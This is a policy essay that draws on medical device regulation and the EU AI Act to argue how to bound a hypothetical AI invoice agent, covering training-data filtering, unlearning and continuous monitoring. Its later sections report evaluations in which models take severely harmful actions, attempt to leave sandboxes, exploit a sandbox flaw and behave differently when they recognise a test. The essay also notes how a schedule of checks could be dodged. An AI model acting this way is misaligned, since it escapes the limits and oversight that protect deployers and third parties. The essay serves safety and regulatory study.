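eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* defines intended use as the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for a product's labelling, usually the manufacturer. "Objective" means that FDA judges the intent from outward evidence, including labels, advertisements, remarks by sales staff, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. If a company labels a laser for removing hair but its sales staff recommend it for treating scars, FDA could conclude that the company also intends it for scars.

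Manufacturers often know that doctors use a device for purposes other than the intended one. Under the current wording, which dates from 2021, that knowledge alone does not make the other use an intended one. A distributor who sells the device for a new purpose has to supply labelling for that purpose. Responsibility for the new use therefore passes to the company that introduced it, but only if that company sells the device and does not merely use it.

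Labelling, which includes the instructions, states the limits of what the manufacturer has shown to be safe. eCFR's *Medical devices; adequate directions for use* requires directions that let a layperson use the device safely for its intended purposes. For prescription devices, the labelling must instead give licensed practitioners the information they need, including hazards and contraindications. A label cannot physically stop anyone from exceeding those limits, so it is more like an instruction in an agent's prompt than a firewall.

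If the same rules applied to the invoice agent, what the developer said about the model would matter a great deal. A developer that recommended the model for payments of up to $5,000 could argue that the firm had departed from the intended use. That defence would be weaker if the developer's setup guide explained how to remove the payment limit, or if its sales staff had suggested doing so. An examiner should therefore read the developer's sales material as well as its safety case.

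### Off-label use

Doctors use a product off-label when they use it for a purpose or type of patient that its labelling does not cover. U.S. Code's *Practice of medicine* (2024) protects a practitioner's authority to use any legally marketed device for any condition, within a legitimate relationship with the patient. The law leaves that decision to the doctor because Congress gave the FDA authority over products, while the states license medical practitioners. There is also a practical reason, since companies rarely test products on every group of patients who might need them.

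The same provision preserves the ban on promoting unapproved uses and FDA's power to restrict a device's sale or distribution. A doctor may therefore use the hair-removal laser on a scar, but its manufacturer may not advertise it for scars. In practice, the advertising rule does not prevent all off-label claims. *Energy-Based Medical Devices in Plastic Surgery* compared the approved uses of popular medical lasers with online claims about them and found that the claims varied widely. Plastic surgeons were just as likely as other providers to make off-label claims.

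Most measured rates of off-label use are for drugs. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* covered 160 common drugs, and *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses* collects figures for particular fields. For devices, NEJM Clinician summarised a registry of patients who received drug-eluting stents, small tubes that hold an artery open and release a drug.

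| Product | What researchers measured | Off-label share |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Uses of 160 common drugs, United States, 2001 | 21% |
| Drugs | Uses of heart drugs in that sample, apart from those for blood pressure and cholesterol | 46% |
| Drugs | Children's outpatient visits that led to an off-label prescription | 62% |
| Drugs | Cancer therapies | 50% to 75% |
| Device | Patients who received a drug-eluting stent, July 2004 to September 2005 | 55% |

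The stent figure is old and covers one product, so it doesn't give a rate for devices in general, but it does show what departures from a label can look like. The most common reasons for counting a patient as off-label were that the doctor had treated more than one narrowing or used an unusually long total length of stent. These were harder cases of the approved treatment, much as a $40,000 bill is a larger case of what the invoice agent already handles.

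*Clinical outcomes and stent thrombosis following off-label use* (2007) reported that patients in the off-label group had more adverse outcomes, both in hospital and after a year, and accounted for most of the clots in stents. Some of the difference may be because these patients more often had heart failure or had already had a heart attack or bypass surgery. Whatever the cause, the trials that supported approval provided little evidence about them. A safety case for $5,000 payments would likewise provide little evidence about $50,000 payments.

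For a time, FDA could not ban a device for one dangerous use if the device was legal for other uses. It tried to ban electrical stimulation devices for treating aggressive or self-injurious behaviour, but in 2021 a federal appeals court ruled 2-1 that this regulated the practice of medicine, as Pink Sheet, a trade publication, reported. Congress changed the law in December 2022. Under the amended U.S. Code, FDA can ban a device for a single intended use, and the protection for off-label use no longer covers the banned use. A bounded-operation law would benefit from including this power from the start.

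### Predetermined change control plans

Manufacturers also change their own devices. They normally need a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, a requirement poorly suited to software that improves with new data. Section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, also enacted in December 2022, lets FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make any change consistent with the plan without applying again.

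The statute requires the device to be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a manufacturer cannot get approval for an unsafe or ineffective device by promising to fix it later.

The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), asks for three parts:

1. **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists each planned change and the performance it expects afterwards.
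2. **Modification protocol.** For each change, the manufacturer sets out how it will manage data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It fixes the passing scores in advance.
3. **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, and explains how the tests will keep the risks under control.

In a legal summary, Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note that the guidance also explains when a modification still needs a new submission. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that a plan does not give blanket permission for new intended uses or for replacing the model freely.

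FDA's 2024 edition of the guidance uses invented products to show which changes a plan covers. One is software that analyses images of skin lesions for doctors. Its plan allows new phones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification, so the manufacturer can add two such phones after testing them. It would need a new submission to use a heat-sensing camera, which the plan does not mention, or to offer the software directly to patients. The analysis might be the same for patients, but their use of the software would create risks that the plan does not address.

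In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan lists this change, but the manufacturer cannot obtain the reference standard it promised to test against, so it uses a different one. It needs a new submission even though the change was on the list. Otherwise a company could keep its permission to make a change while replacing the promised test with an easier one.

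In a third example, the manufacturer wants to reduce false alarms from a patient monitor without losing much sensitivity, the share of real emergencies that the monitor detects. The plan limits the loss relative to the original device. Suppose the permitted loss is two percentage points. If the manufacturer compared each update with the previous one, ten updates could each pass the test and together lower sensitivity by 20 points. Comparing each update with the original keeps the total loss to two points or less.

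FDA recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes. The plan should state whether each change will happen automatically and whether it will be the same everywhere or vary between hospitals. The manufacturer should describe the conditions that justify any local changes. Departing from a plan would generally make the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and FDA could seize it or seek a court order.

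At least one manufacturer has updated a product in this way. Fibresolve is an AI system that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the manufacturer also had to check that the update was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

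Few others have followed. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of the 794 devices, or 5.4%, had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The researchers looked for the three parts and a scheme for notifying users, and found all four elements in 72% of the plans. They suspect that unidentified barriers are discouraging manufacturers.

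Another explanation is that most manufacturers do not change their models much. By June 2026 FDA had authorised more than 1,500 machine-learning devices, and *AEGIS* reports that manufacturers generally lock the models once they are on the market. The plans therefore have a short record, mostly with products that have narrow uses. An examiner can borrow their structure, but there is little evidence yet of how well the plans prevent harm.

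### Drugs restricted to certified settings

Under section 505-1 of the same Act, FDA can go beyond labels and restrict where people obtain or take some dangerous drugs. It can require the pharmacies or clinics that dispense a drug to be specially certified, or limit the drug to settings such as hospitals. When FDA approved esketamine, a nasal spray for depression, in 2019, it required patients to take the drug in a certified clinic and stay under observation for at least two hours. The drug can cause sedation and a feeling of detachment, and some people misuse it.

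These restrictions limit how the drug is used without changing the drug itself. They are the closest medical precedent for accepting external limits, and they are stronger than a label because the supplier ships only to certified sites. A doctor who thinks the observation period is unnecessary cannot order the spray for a patient to use at home. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview was a private version of this arrangement.

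The restriction works only where patients cannot get the drug another way. Ketamine, an older anaesthetic, is an equal mix of esketamine and its mirror image. Doctors can prescribe ketamine off-label without a certified clinic, and in 2023 the FDA warned about specially prepared ketamine products that patients were taking at home. Similarly, a certified environment could bound a model that its developer supplies only to approved deployers, but not one with published weights.

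### Modification and transfer of duties under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, users who depart from the stated purpose must in some cases take over the provider's duties.

The Act's "intended purpose", which resembles the American term, is the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as shown in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new assessment, even if the system stays with its current deployer.

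Article 43(4) makes an exception, much like an American change control plan, for systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider determined the changes in advance and included them in the technical documentation. Other planned changes may not require reassessment either, because the definition covers only changes that the provider did not plan. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the advance description must be. A provider might write only "improvements to performance", which would cover almost any change.

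A pending reform of the EU's medical device rules would also add change control plans. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that these plans would help only with changes a manufacturer can anticipate when it applies, which is often impossible for the most innovative systems. Regulators elsewhere are also moving towards such plans. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for them.

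Article 25 determines when a deployer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system. There are three triggers:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

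The invoice firm's July decision would meet the third condition, because recruitment software is high-risk. The firm would take on all the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment. The original provider would normally have to give the firm information and technical access, but not if it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. In that case, the firm could be responsible for a model it cannot examine.

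The June decision would probably have no such effect, because a higher payment limit does not change the agent's purpose. A bounded-operation rule would have to treat it as the more serious change, because it raises the possible loss on each payment tenfold.

Separate rules determine who becomes the provider of a modified general-purpose model. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested that a business becomes the provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Lifting a spending cap or opening a firewall uses no training computation, so a deployer could remove every external limit without coming near that threshold.

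The high-risk rules are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A firm that repurposed its agent in December 2026 would not yet take on a provider's duties.

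### A change control plan for the invoice agent

The following plan is invented. It assumes the firm has added the $60,000 daily total, requires an employee to release each payment, and stops the agent at 250,000 tokens per invoice. The table combines the description of modifications with the protocol for testing them.

| Change the firm may make | Test | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower any limit | Read the setting back from the running system | The new value is in force |
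| Raise the daily total to at most $80,000, for up to five days a quarter | Submit two simultaneous payments that together exceed the new total | The payment service refuses one, and the old total returns on a fixed date |
| Move to a newer version of the same developer's model | Run 300 doctored invoices, 1,000 genuine ones and repeated escape attempts in a copy of the environment | No false payment and no escape; accuracy within one percentage point of the version the examiner approved |
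| Reword the agent's instructions | Run the same invoices | The same results |
| Install a security fix in the gateway or firewall | Attempt forbidden and allowed connections, within 24 hours of an urgent fix | Only the allowed connections succeed |

The number of doctored invoices depends on how confident the examiner wants to be. If the model fell for 1% of such invoices, it would have only about a 5% chance of getting through 300 without a mistake. A clean result is therefore fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 1%, though only for the kinds of fraud in the test. The firm should keep the doctored invoices secret and replace some of them each time, or somebody may adjust the agent's instructions until it passes.

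The impact assessment would cover the consequences of each change. The higher daily total increases the firm's maximum loss by $20,000 in one day and by $100,000 over five days. A newer model may need fewer tokens for the same attack, so the plan requires new escape attempts. The firm should not raise the daily total in the same week it changes the model, because a fault in the new version would then cost more.

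Several changes would remain outside the plan and need the examiner's approval:

- raising the $5,000 limit on a payment;
- letting the agent release payments itself;
- using the agent for anything except invoices;
- switching to another developer's model;
- adding a tool that opens a new route for data;
- changing the plan.

Both the June and the July decisions are on that list. In June, an employee could easily have paid the builder by hand instead.

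The plan must also require the firm to return to the last version that passed if an update fails after release. Model providers retire old versions, however, so the firm must also be able to switch the agent off and have staff process the invoices. The gateway should compare every limit with the plan and stop the agent if any limit is looser than the plan allows, and the approval would lapse at the same moment.

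### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Doctors have years of training and a licence that a state board can revoke. The manager who raised the payment limit needed no qualification and may not have known what the limit was for. The risks also fall on different people. A doctor who uses a device off-label normally treats a patient who can ask questions and refuse, whereas an agent that breaks into a host harms people who have never heard of the firm.

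A bounded-operation law should therefore not give deployers the freedom doctors have to go beyond approved uses. The safer default is to let a deployer use a system only within its approved purpose and limits until the examiner agrees to more. Some unapproved uses are valuable, as they are in medicine, and this rule would prevent or delay them. The law could limit this drawback by letting deployers change anything that cannot affect a serious harm, such as the layout of the agent's reports.

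Deployers can also change external limits much faster than manufacturers change medical devices. A manufacturer plans an update for months and releases it to every hospital, while a deployer can raise a cap overnight and restore it by morning. An inspector who came once a year would find nothing wrong. FDA's plans also bind the manufacturer, whereas the person most likely to loosen an external limit is the user. Someone outside the firm should control the most important limits. For example, the firm's bank could refuse to raise the payment limit without the examiner's consent and keep a record of every request.

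General-purpose models also fit badly into a system built around intended use. A stent has one use, but the developer of a general-purpose model might list hundreds and truthfully say that it intends all of them. FDA has not settled how to handle such models even within medicine. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

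Given those differences, a law could assign responsibility according to who made the change and who encouraged it. The invoice firm would be responsible for the payment limit and the job applications. The developer would be responsible for its claims about the model, for updates it imposes on customers, and for any limit it advised them to remove. A reseller who advertised the agent for recruitment would be responsible for that use. The law should be stricter than the device rules in one respect. A developer that knows a customer has removed a limit against a severe harm should have to act, for instance by suspending the account, even if it never intended the new use.

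Assigning responsibility this way covers changes that somebody decides to make, but a model can also gain an ability that nobody planned. In FDA's patient-monitor example, the retrained software turns out to predict emergencies, which the original could not do. The manufacturer needs a new submission because it wants to add prediction to the device's approved uses. A model that has learned to write working attack code would be just as dangerous if the developer never advertised that ability.

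## Judging what can be shown about the model itself

Changing a setting can remove an external limit. A limit in the model's weights is harder to change by accident, and a stolen or re-hosted copy would still have it. This is the main argument for making the law require intrinsic bounds. But an applicant who claims such a bound should have to explain what produced it and what would undo it, just as an applicant who relies on a firewall must.

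The claim may be about inability (the model lacks the knowledge or skill) or disposition (the model could do the thing but tends not to). An experiment in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) separates the two. The company built a simplified simulation of the break-in at Hugging Face, with easy exploits so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill. None of its eight production models attacked. Anthropic had also trained a variant of one of them, Claude Opus 4.8, to be more willing to cheat on its tasks, and this variant attacked in 38% of runs. The ordinary version presumably had the skill to attack too.

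Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also treats the two separately. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", and makes other claims about misalignment. These are all judgements of likelihood, and the report lists as a limitation that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes. An examiner should be suspicious of an applicant who says that a model cannot do something, since even a developer with full access to its model does not claim that.

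### Training a small model for one task

The simplest way to limit a model is to restrict its training data and the form of its output so that it does very little. A protein language model, for example, reads sequences of amino acids and predicts the missing ones. It cannot write a fraudulent email because it cannot output English. An examiner can confirm this from the model's design instead of inferring it from failed attempts to make the model write one.

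A narrow model can still be dangerous within its own subject. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that people could misuse specialised biological models to help design hazardous pathogens. Some developers therefore leave viruses out of the training data. To test this safeguard, the researchers trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters (weights), with and without data on viral proteins.

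Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. The largest models lost the most. But further training restored almost all of the lost performance, and even for the largest model this cost less than $80 in computing. Some of the ability also returned after training on data that the filter had allowed. The cost of recovery rose with model size, so it might become a real obstacle for much bigger models. The researchers trained each model only once, and they measured prediction, which is only a proxy for the ability to cause harm.

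A narrow model's design can support a firm claim about harms outside its subject, but a claim about harms within that subject lasts only as long as the filter keeps working.

### Filtering the training data

General-purpose models need a different approach because they can write about anything. The best-known experiment is by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of text. One model received the full collection. For the others, the researchers first removed text related to biological threats, using up to two stages:

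1. A program searched every document for terms on a blocklist and flagged those with at least two, which was about 8% of the main collection.
2. A classifier, a small model that had learned from labelled examples, decided which flagged documents to discard.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded everything the program had flagged. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

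The researchers tested the result with a public set of multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge related to biological threats. The original set was a poor test of ignorance, because always choosing the longest of the four answers would score 46%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a test in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models scored near chance on that test, with no visible loss of general knowledge.

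The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. That is more than ten times as much training as safeguards added after training could withstand. Training on unrelated encyclopaedia text did not restore the knowledge either.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is still not much training. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data. Such data may be the main obstacle, since the research data and tests used in the experiment cost more than $200,000 to create. In that case, the strength of the bound depends partly on who can obtain the data, which is not a fact about the model.

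#### Later experiments

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (January 2026), Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in because their models, at 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring. The largest filtered model scored at about chance on two medical exams. An unfiltered model needed only a 7,000th of the computation to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model, and about a 30th to match a model trained with whole documents removed.

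The figure of 7,000 measures how little the model learned about medicine from its original training. An applicant could easily misuse it as evidence that restoring the knowledge would take 7,000 times as much work.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured that work directly. They filtered medical documents out of the training data and also interrupted training at regular intervals to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical articles each model needed before it could predict such articles as well as an unfiltered one. For models with about a billion parameters, the results were:

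| Method | Further training needed | Compared with filtering documents |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million tokens | 1 |
| Filtering documents, then removing knowledge after training | 0.15 million tokens | 1.5 times |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million tokens | 2.2 times |
| Filtering documents and suppressing the subject during training | 2.09 million tokens | 20 times |

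The twentyfold improvement is impressive and grew with the size of the model, but 2.09 million tokens is only roughly the length of 20 books, and about 0.01% of the model's original training data. An examiner who saw only the last column would get much too favorable an impression of the result.

These amounts are also far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. The models were smaller, and the researchers measured something different. A model probably relearns a subject's general style and vocabulary well before it can answer precise questions about the subject. In the DETER experiment, after the suppressed model had caught up with the filtered one at predicting medical articles, it was still worse at answering medical questions. The applicant should therefore state which ability the testers tried to restore and how much training they used in absolute terms.

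Filtering seems to work better for some subjects than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts that appear in only a small part of the training data. Filtering has not reliably prevented toxic language or compliance with harmful requests, which do not depend on precise facts. It would probably work poorly for attack code too, because writing such code requires the same knowledge as ordinary programming, which a developer could hardly remove from a model it wanted to sell to programmers.

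### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning changes a finished model so that it no longer shows knowledge of a subject. One method, circuit breaking, trains the model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material while leaving other processing alone. It appeals to developers because they do not have to train a new model.

O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering in ordinary tests, and slightly better on multiple-choice questions. But it was much less durable, because further training on unrelated text quickly made it ineffective. A business that trained such a model further on its own documents could destroy the safeguard without noticing. An examiner who accepts unlearning as evidence should therefore require new tests after any further training.

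*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a compromise between filtering and unlearning that confines an unwanted subject to a designated set of parameters during training, so that the developer can erase them afterwards. Material that the developer failed to label tends to end up in the same parameters, so labeling mistakes do less harm than they would with a filter.

Maiwald and colleagues point out that this approach also lets a developer keep two versions of a model, one with the ability for trusted users and one without it for everyone else. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 instead share one underlying model. If Anthropic could make Fable by erasing part of Mythos, a stolen copy of Fable would keep at least some protection.

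### Training a model to refuse or stop

In refusal training, developers change a model's disposition by giving it examples of harmful requests and rewarding it for declining them. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites research which found that such training often adds a "wrapper" over abilities the model still has, and warns that the resulting safety behaviour can be fragile.

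Refusal training can work better if the developer filters the data first. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline health questions and answer everything else. The model whose training data had individual medical tokens filtered out declined health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without declining many more harmless requests. They think this worked because the model only had to distinguish unfamiliar subjects from familiar ones. The model whose data had whole documents filtered out did much worse, refusing harmless questions almost as often as health questions.

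Training a model to stop is newer. Anthropic takes an ordinary task, adds a legitimate obstacle that makes it impossible, and rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. The company had a few early exercises of this kind when it was training Claude Mythos 5. It trained one version of the model with them and one without, and released the one without, partly because employees found it much more usable. Its alignment tests at the time showed only a small difference between the two versions, within the normal variation between training runs.

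Anthropic now considers that decision a mistake. It later compared Mythos 5 with a version that had received more of this training, and scored both for biased reasoning on a scale of 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The average was about 4.1 for Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the other version. The training evidently helps, but it did not remove the problem. The greater concern for an examiner is that Anthropic's own tests had given so little warning when it chose between the two versions.

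Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose limiting a broader disposition. They would measure how rigidly a system holds its preferences, how independently it works and how persistently it pursues a goal. Developers could then raise or lower each by adjusting the model's internal activity, and regulators could set a ceiling. The proposal still needs testing. Because the adjustment happens while the model runs, a copy of the weights would not include it, so an examiner should treat it as an external limit even though it acts inside the model.

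### Anthropic's replication tests

After the 2026 incidents, in which its models reached real systems during hacking tests, Anthropic built simulations to measure how often they would behave similarly. One was a misconfigured hacking exercise that the model could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. An AI auditor ran the simulation and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system.

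A second set of simulations used ordinary work such as software engineering. The model could finish its task only by probing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox. The table gives the results for five of the eight models:

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
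| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |

The percentages for the hacking exercise come from 150 runs, and Anthropic advises caution in reading them. The auditor was looking for misbehaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, and nobody knows how often such conditions arise in normal use. When the newer models acted harmfully, they always stated, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore unsure how far the results apply to the real world, but it is still concerned that the newer models took any harmful actions.

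#### Why a lower rate is not a bound

The newer models did much better than Mythos 5, and a firm choosing between them should take that into account. But a 31% rate of severely harmful action doesn't show that a model is bounded, because a bound would rule the action out. If an agent with that rate met ten such situations, each independent of the others, it would have about a 98% chance of taking at least one severely harmful action.

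Even a measured rate of zero would not be enough to show that the model itself is bounded. If a model did nothing harmful in 150 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as 2% in that test, and higher in other situations. Sonnet 4.6 had a lower rate than Opus 5 in the hacking exercise but tried to leave its sandbox far more often. Mythos 5.1 made no recorded attempt to leave its sandbox in the simulations, but Anthropic reports that an outside partner saw it exploit a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated that incident low severity.

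A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, a judge using interpretability tools found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. The share was 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

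The post criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model that recognises a test may behave better because it expects to be watched, or worse, as in the hacking exercise, because it expects no real harm, so an examiner cannot assume that the real rate is worse than the measured one. Without an estimate of the effect, nobody can correct the measured rate.

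A new version of a model also does not always improve on the last. In Anthropic's test of biased reasoning, Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4, and its successor, Mythos 5, scored about 4, which is worse. A safety case that relies on a model's disposition should therefore cover only one named version, as should a safety case that relies on a quota.

### Proving that an ability is absent

A single success proves that a model has an ability, provided that it didn't guess or find a shortcut. If the model keeps failing, testers know only that their methods didn't work. It may lack the ability, or it may need a better prompt, more attempts, another tool or some further training. O'Brien and colleagues made their attacks as strong as they could, but still describe the results as only a lower bound on how badly the model could behave.

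Reviewers can also disagree about the same model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), an external review of part of the company's August report, drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A law that depended on whether a model had crossed such a threshold would produce similar disputes, and few examiners would have as much access as METR had.

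The developer should not be the only one to run the further training that an inability argument requires. Independent testers should have the model's weights and enough computing time to run this training themselves. They should also choose some of the methods, since a developer could otherwise stop testing once its model had passed.

#### How tools change a fixed model

The system around a model can gain abilities while the model's weights stay exactly the same. O'Brien and colleagues showed this with 1,000 questions based on biology papers. Their filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer, even though the filter had kept that knowledge out of the weights. Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the passage, but no safeguard or combination of safeguards withstood further training together with supplied information.

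The web search tool that the invoice firm added in April could therefore have invalidated a claim that its agent had no knowledge of a dangerous subject, even if the model's weights contained none. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could use the same search tool directly, so the model would add less where the information is easy to find. That is less reassuring if the material is hard to understand and the model can explain it.

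The researchers also see a use for this weakness. A provider that keeps control of the weights could filter a subject out of its model, put the material in a separate database, and open the database only to trusted users. That would be a sensible design, but the database's access rules would limit everyone else, so a bound that began as intrinsic to the model would depend on a restricted credential.

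More computation can have a similar effect, as AISI found in its hacking tests. An applicant who claims that a model can't do something should therefore state which tools and what token budget the testers used, and repeat the tests if the deployment will have more of either.

### Intrinsic claims an examiner could accept today

The evidence supports some claims about models, though most are narrower than an applicant would like.

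| System | Claim the examiner could accept | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow model whose output cannot express the harm | The model cannot cause that harm | The design confirms it, and no other software turns the output into something more powerful |
| A general-purpose model with filtered training data, whose developer keeps the weights | The model lacks detailed knowledge of the filtered subject | Testers tried to restore it by further training, no tool supplies it, and the claim has an expiry date |
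| The same model with published weights | Restoring the knowledge takes at least a stated amount of training and data | The examiner treats this as a delay, not as an inability |
| A model that has had knowledge removed after training | This version does not show the knowledge in the stated tests | Nobody trains it further without new tests |
| A model that has learned to refuse or stop | It did so at a stated rate in stated tests | The claim supports other safeguards and does not replace them |

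The list does not include the claim that a leading general-purpose model cannot attack computer systems. Anthropic could not make that claim about Mythos, and the developer of any model that writes software well would struggle to make it. An examiner should probably reject it unless the developer has found a method that isn't yet public.

The invoice firm could get an intrinsic bound by replacing its general-purpose agent with a small model that reads an invoice and returns only a supplier number, an amount and a due date. Ordinary software would then prepare the payment from those values. The small model could not write an exploit or an email if its developer had built it for this task, rather than telling a general-purpose model to answer in that format. It would still misread some amounts, so the firm would still need its payment limits. It also could not chase a missing invoice or answer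 a supplier's question, and the firm may have wanted an agent for those tasks.

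## Certifying and continuously verifying the environment

Even if the model could only read invoices, both the firm and the examiner would depend on the firm's payment limits, but the examiner runs none of the systems that enforce them. The firm runs the gateway and the firewall, while other companies run the accounting system, the payment service and the model provider's API. The examiner can read every setting on a visit in January, but by March has only the firm's word that the settings haven't changed, unless the approval includes a way to check.

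### What a certificate covers

A certificate records that an assessor was satisfied on a certain date that a system met a list of requirements. The assessor agrees with the firm which machines and services are in scope, reads its procedures, interviews staff, collects settings from the running systems and tests a sample of the controls. Sampling can miss a lot. If the firm made 40 permission changes last year and one of them was wrong, an assessor who checks five at random has a one in eight chance of picking it.

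Many cloud companies already have a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines their security controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. An ISO 27001 certificate covers how a company manages information security as a whole. An examiner can use these documents as background, but they won't show whether the invoice agent's firewall allows three hosts or four unless somebody put that firewall in scope and tested it.

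FedRAMP's *CSP Continuous Monitoring Strategy Guide* (2018), written for a US government programme that assesses cloud services, has assessors test a fixed list of controls each year, plus others that the responsible official selects. A firm can prepare for the tests on the fixed list, so tests of the controls the official selects are probably more revealing.

A certificate goes out of date when the system changes. If the assessor signs it in January, it will not reflect the mailbox the firm connects in February or the higher payment limit the manager sets in June.

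### How long a fault goes unnoticed

Suppose a fault is equally likely to arise at any time between two inspections and lasts until an inspection finds it. On average it arises halfway through the interval, so it goes unnoticed for half the interval:

| Time between checks | Average time undetected | Longest time undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day |
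| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour |

Only an automatic test can run every hour, and it finds only the faults that its author thought to test for. Let *c* be the share of faults that the hourly test covers, and suppose that an inspection every 90 days finds all the others. Then:

average time undetected = *c* × 30 minutes + (1 − *c*) × 45 days

| Share of faults the hourly test covers | Average time undetected |
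|---|---|
| 70% | 13.5 days |
| 90% | 4.5 days |
| 99% | About 11 hours |

If a test can detect 70% of faults, running it every minute instead of every hour would reduce the average time a fault goes undetected by about 21 minutes. Raising the share of faults it can detect to 90% would reduce that average by nine days. An applicant who advertises "real-time monitoring" should therefore have to list the faults the monitoring can detect.

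The examiner can check that list by planting harmless faults, such as a firewall rule that opens a fourth host under the examiner's control, and seeing whether each one triggers an alert. If the test catches all 30 planted faults, its coverage is probably above 90%, because a test with 90% coverage would have a 4% chance of catching them all. This assumes that the planted faults resemble real ones.

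Some faults don't last until the next check. If a manager lifts a cap for eight hours overnight, an inspection at a random moment in the quarter has about a 0.4% chance of catching it. An hourly test would catch that change, but it would catch a ten-minute change only one time in six, and a manager who knew the schedule could time the change to avoid it. The firm should vary the timing of its tests and also collect each service's own record of changes to its settings.

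Half an hour can also be too long. The coding agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database with a single request. If the payment service lost its daily total, and no employee had to release payments, the invoice agent could empty a $2 million account in 27 minutes by making 400 payments, one every four seconds.

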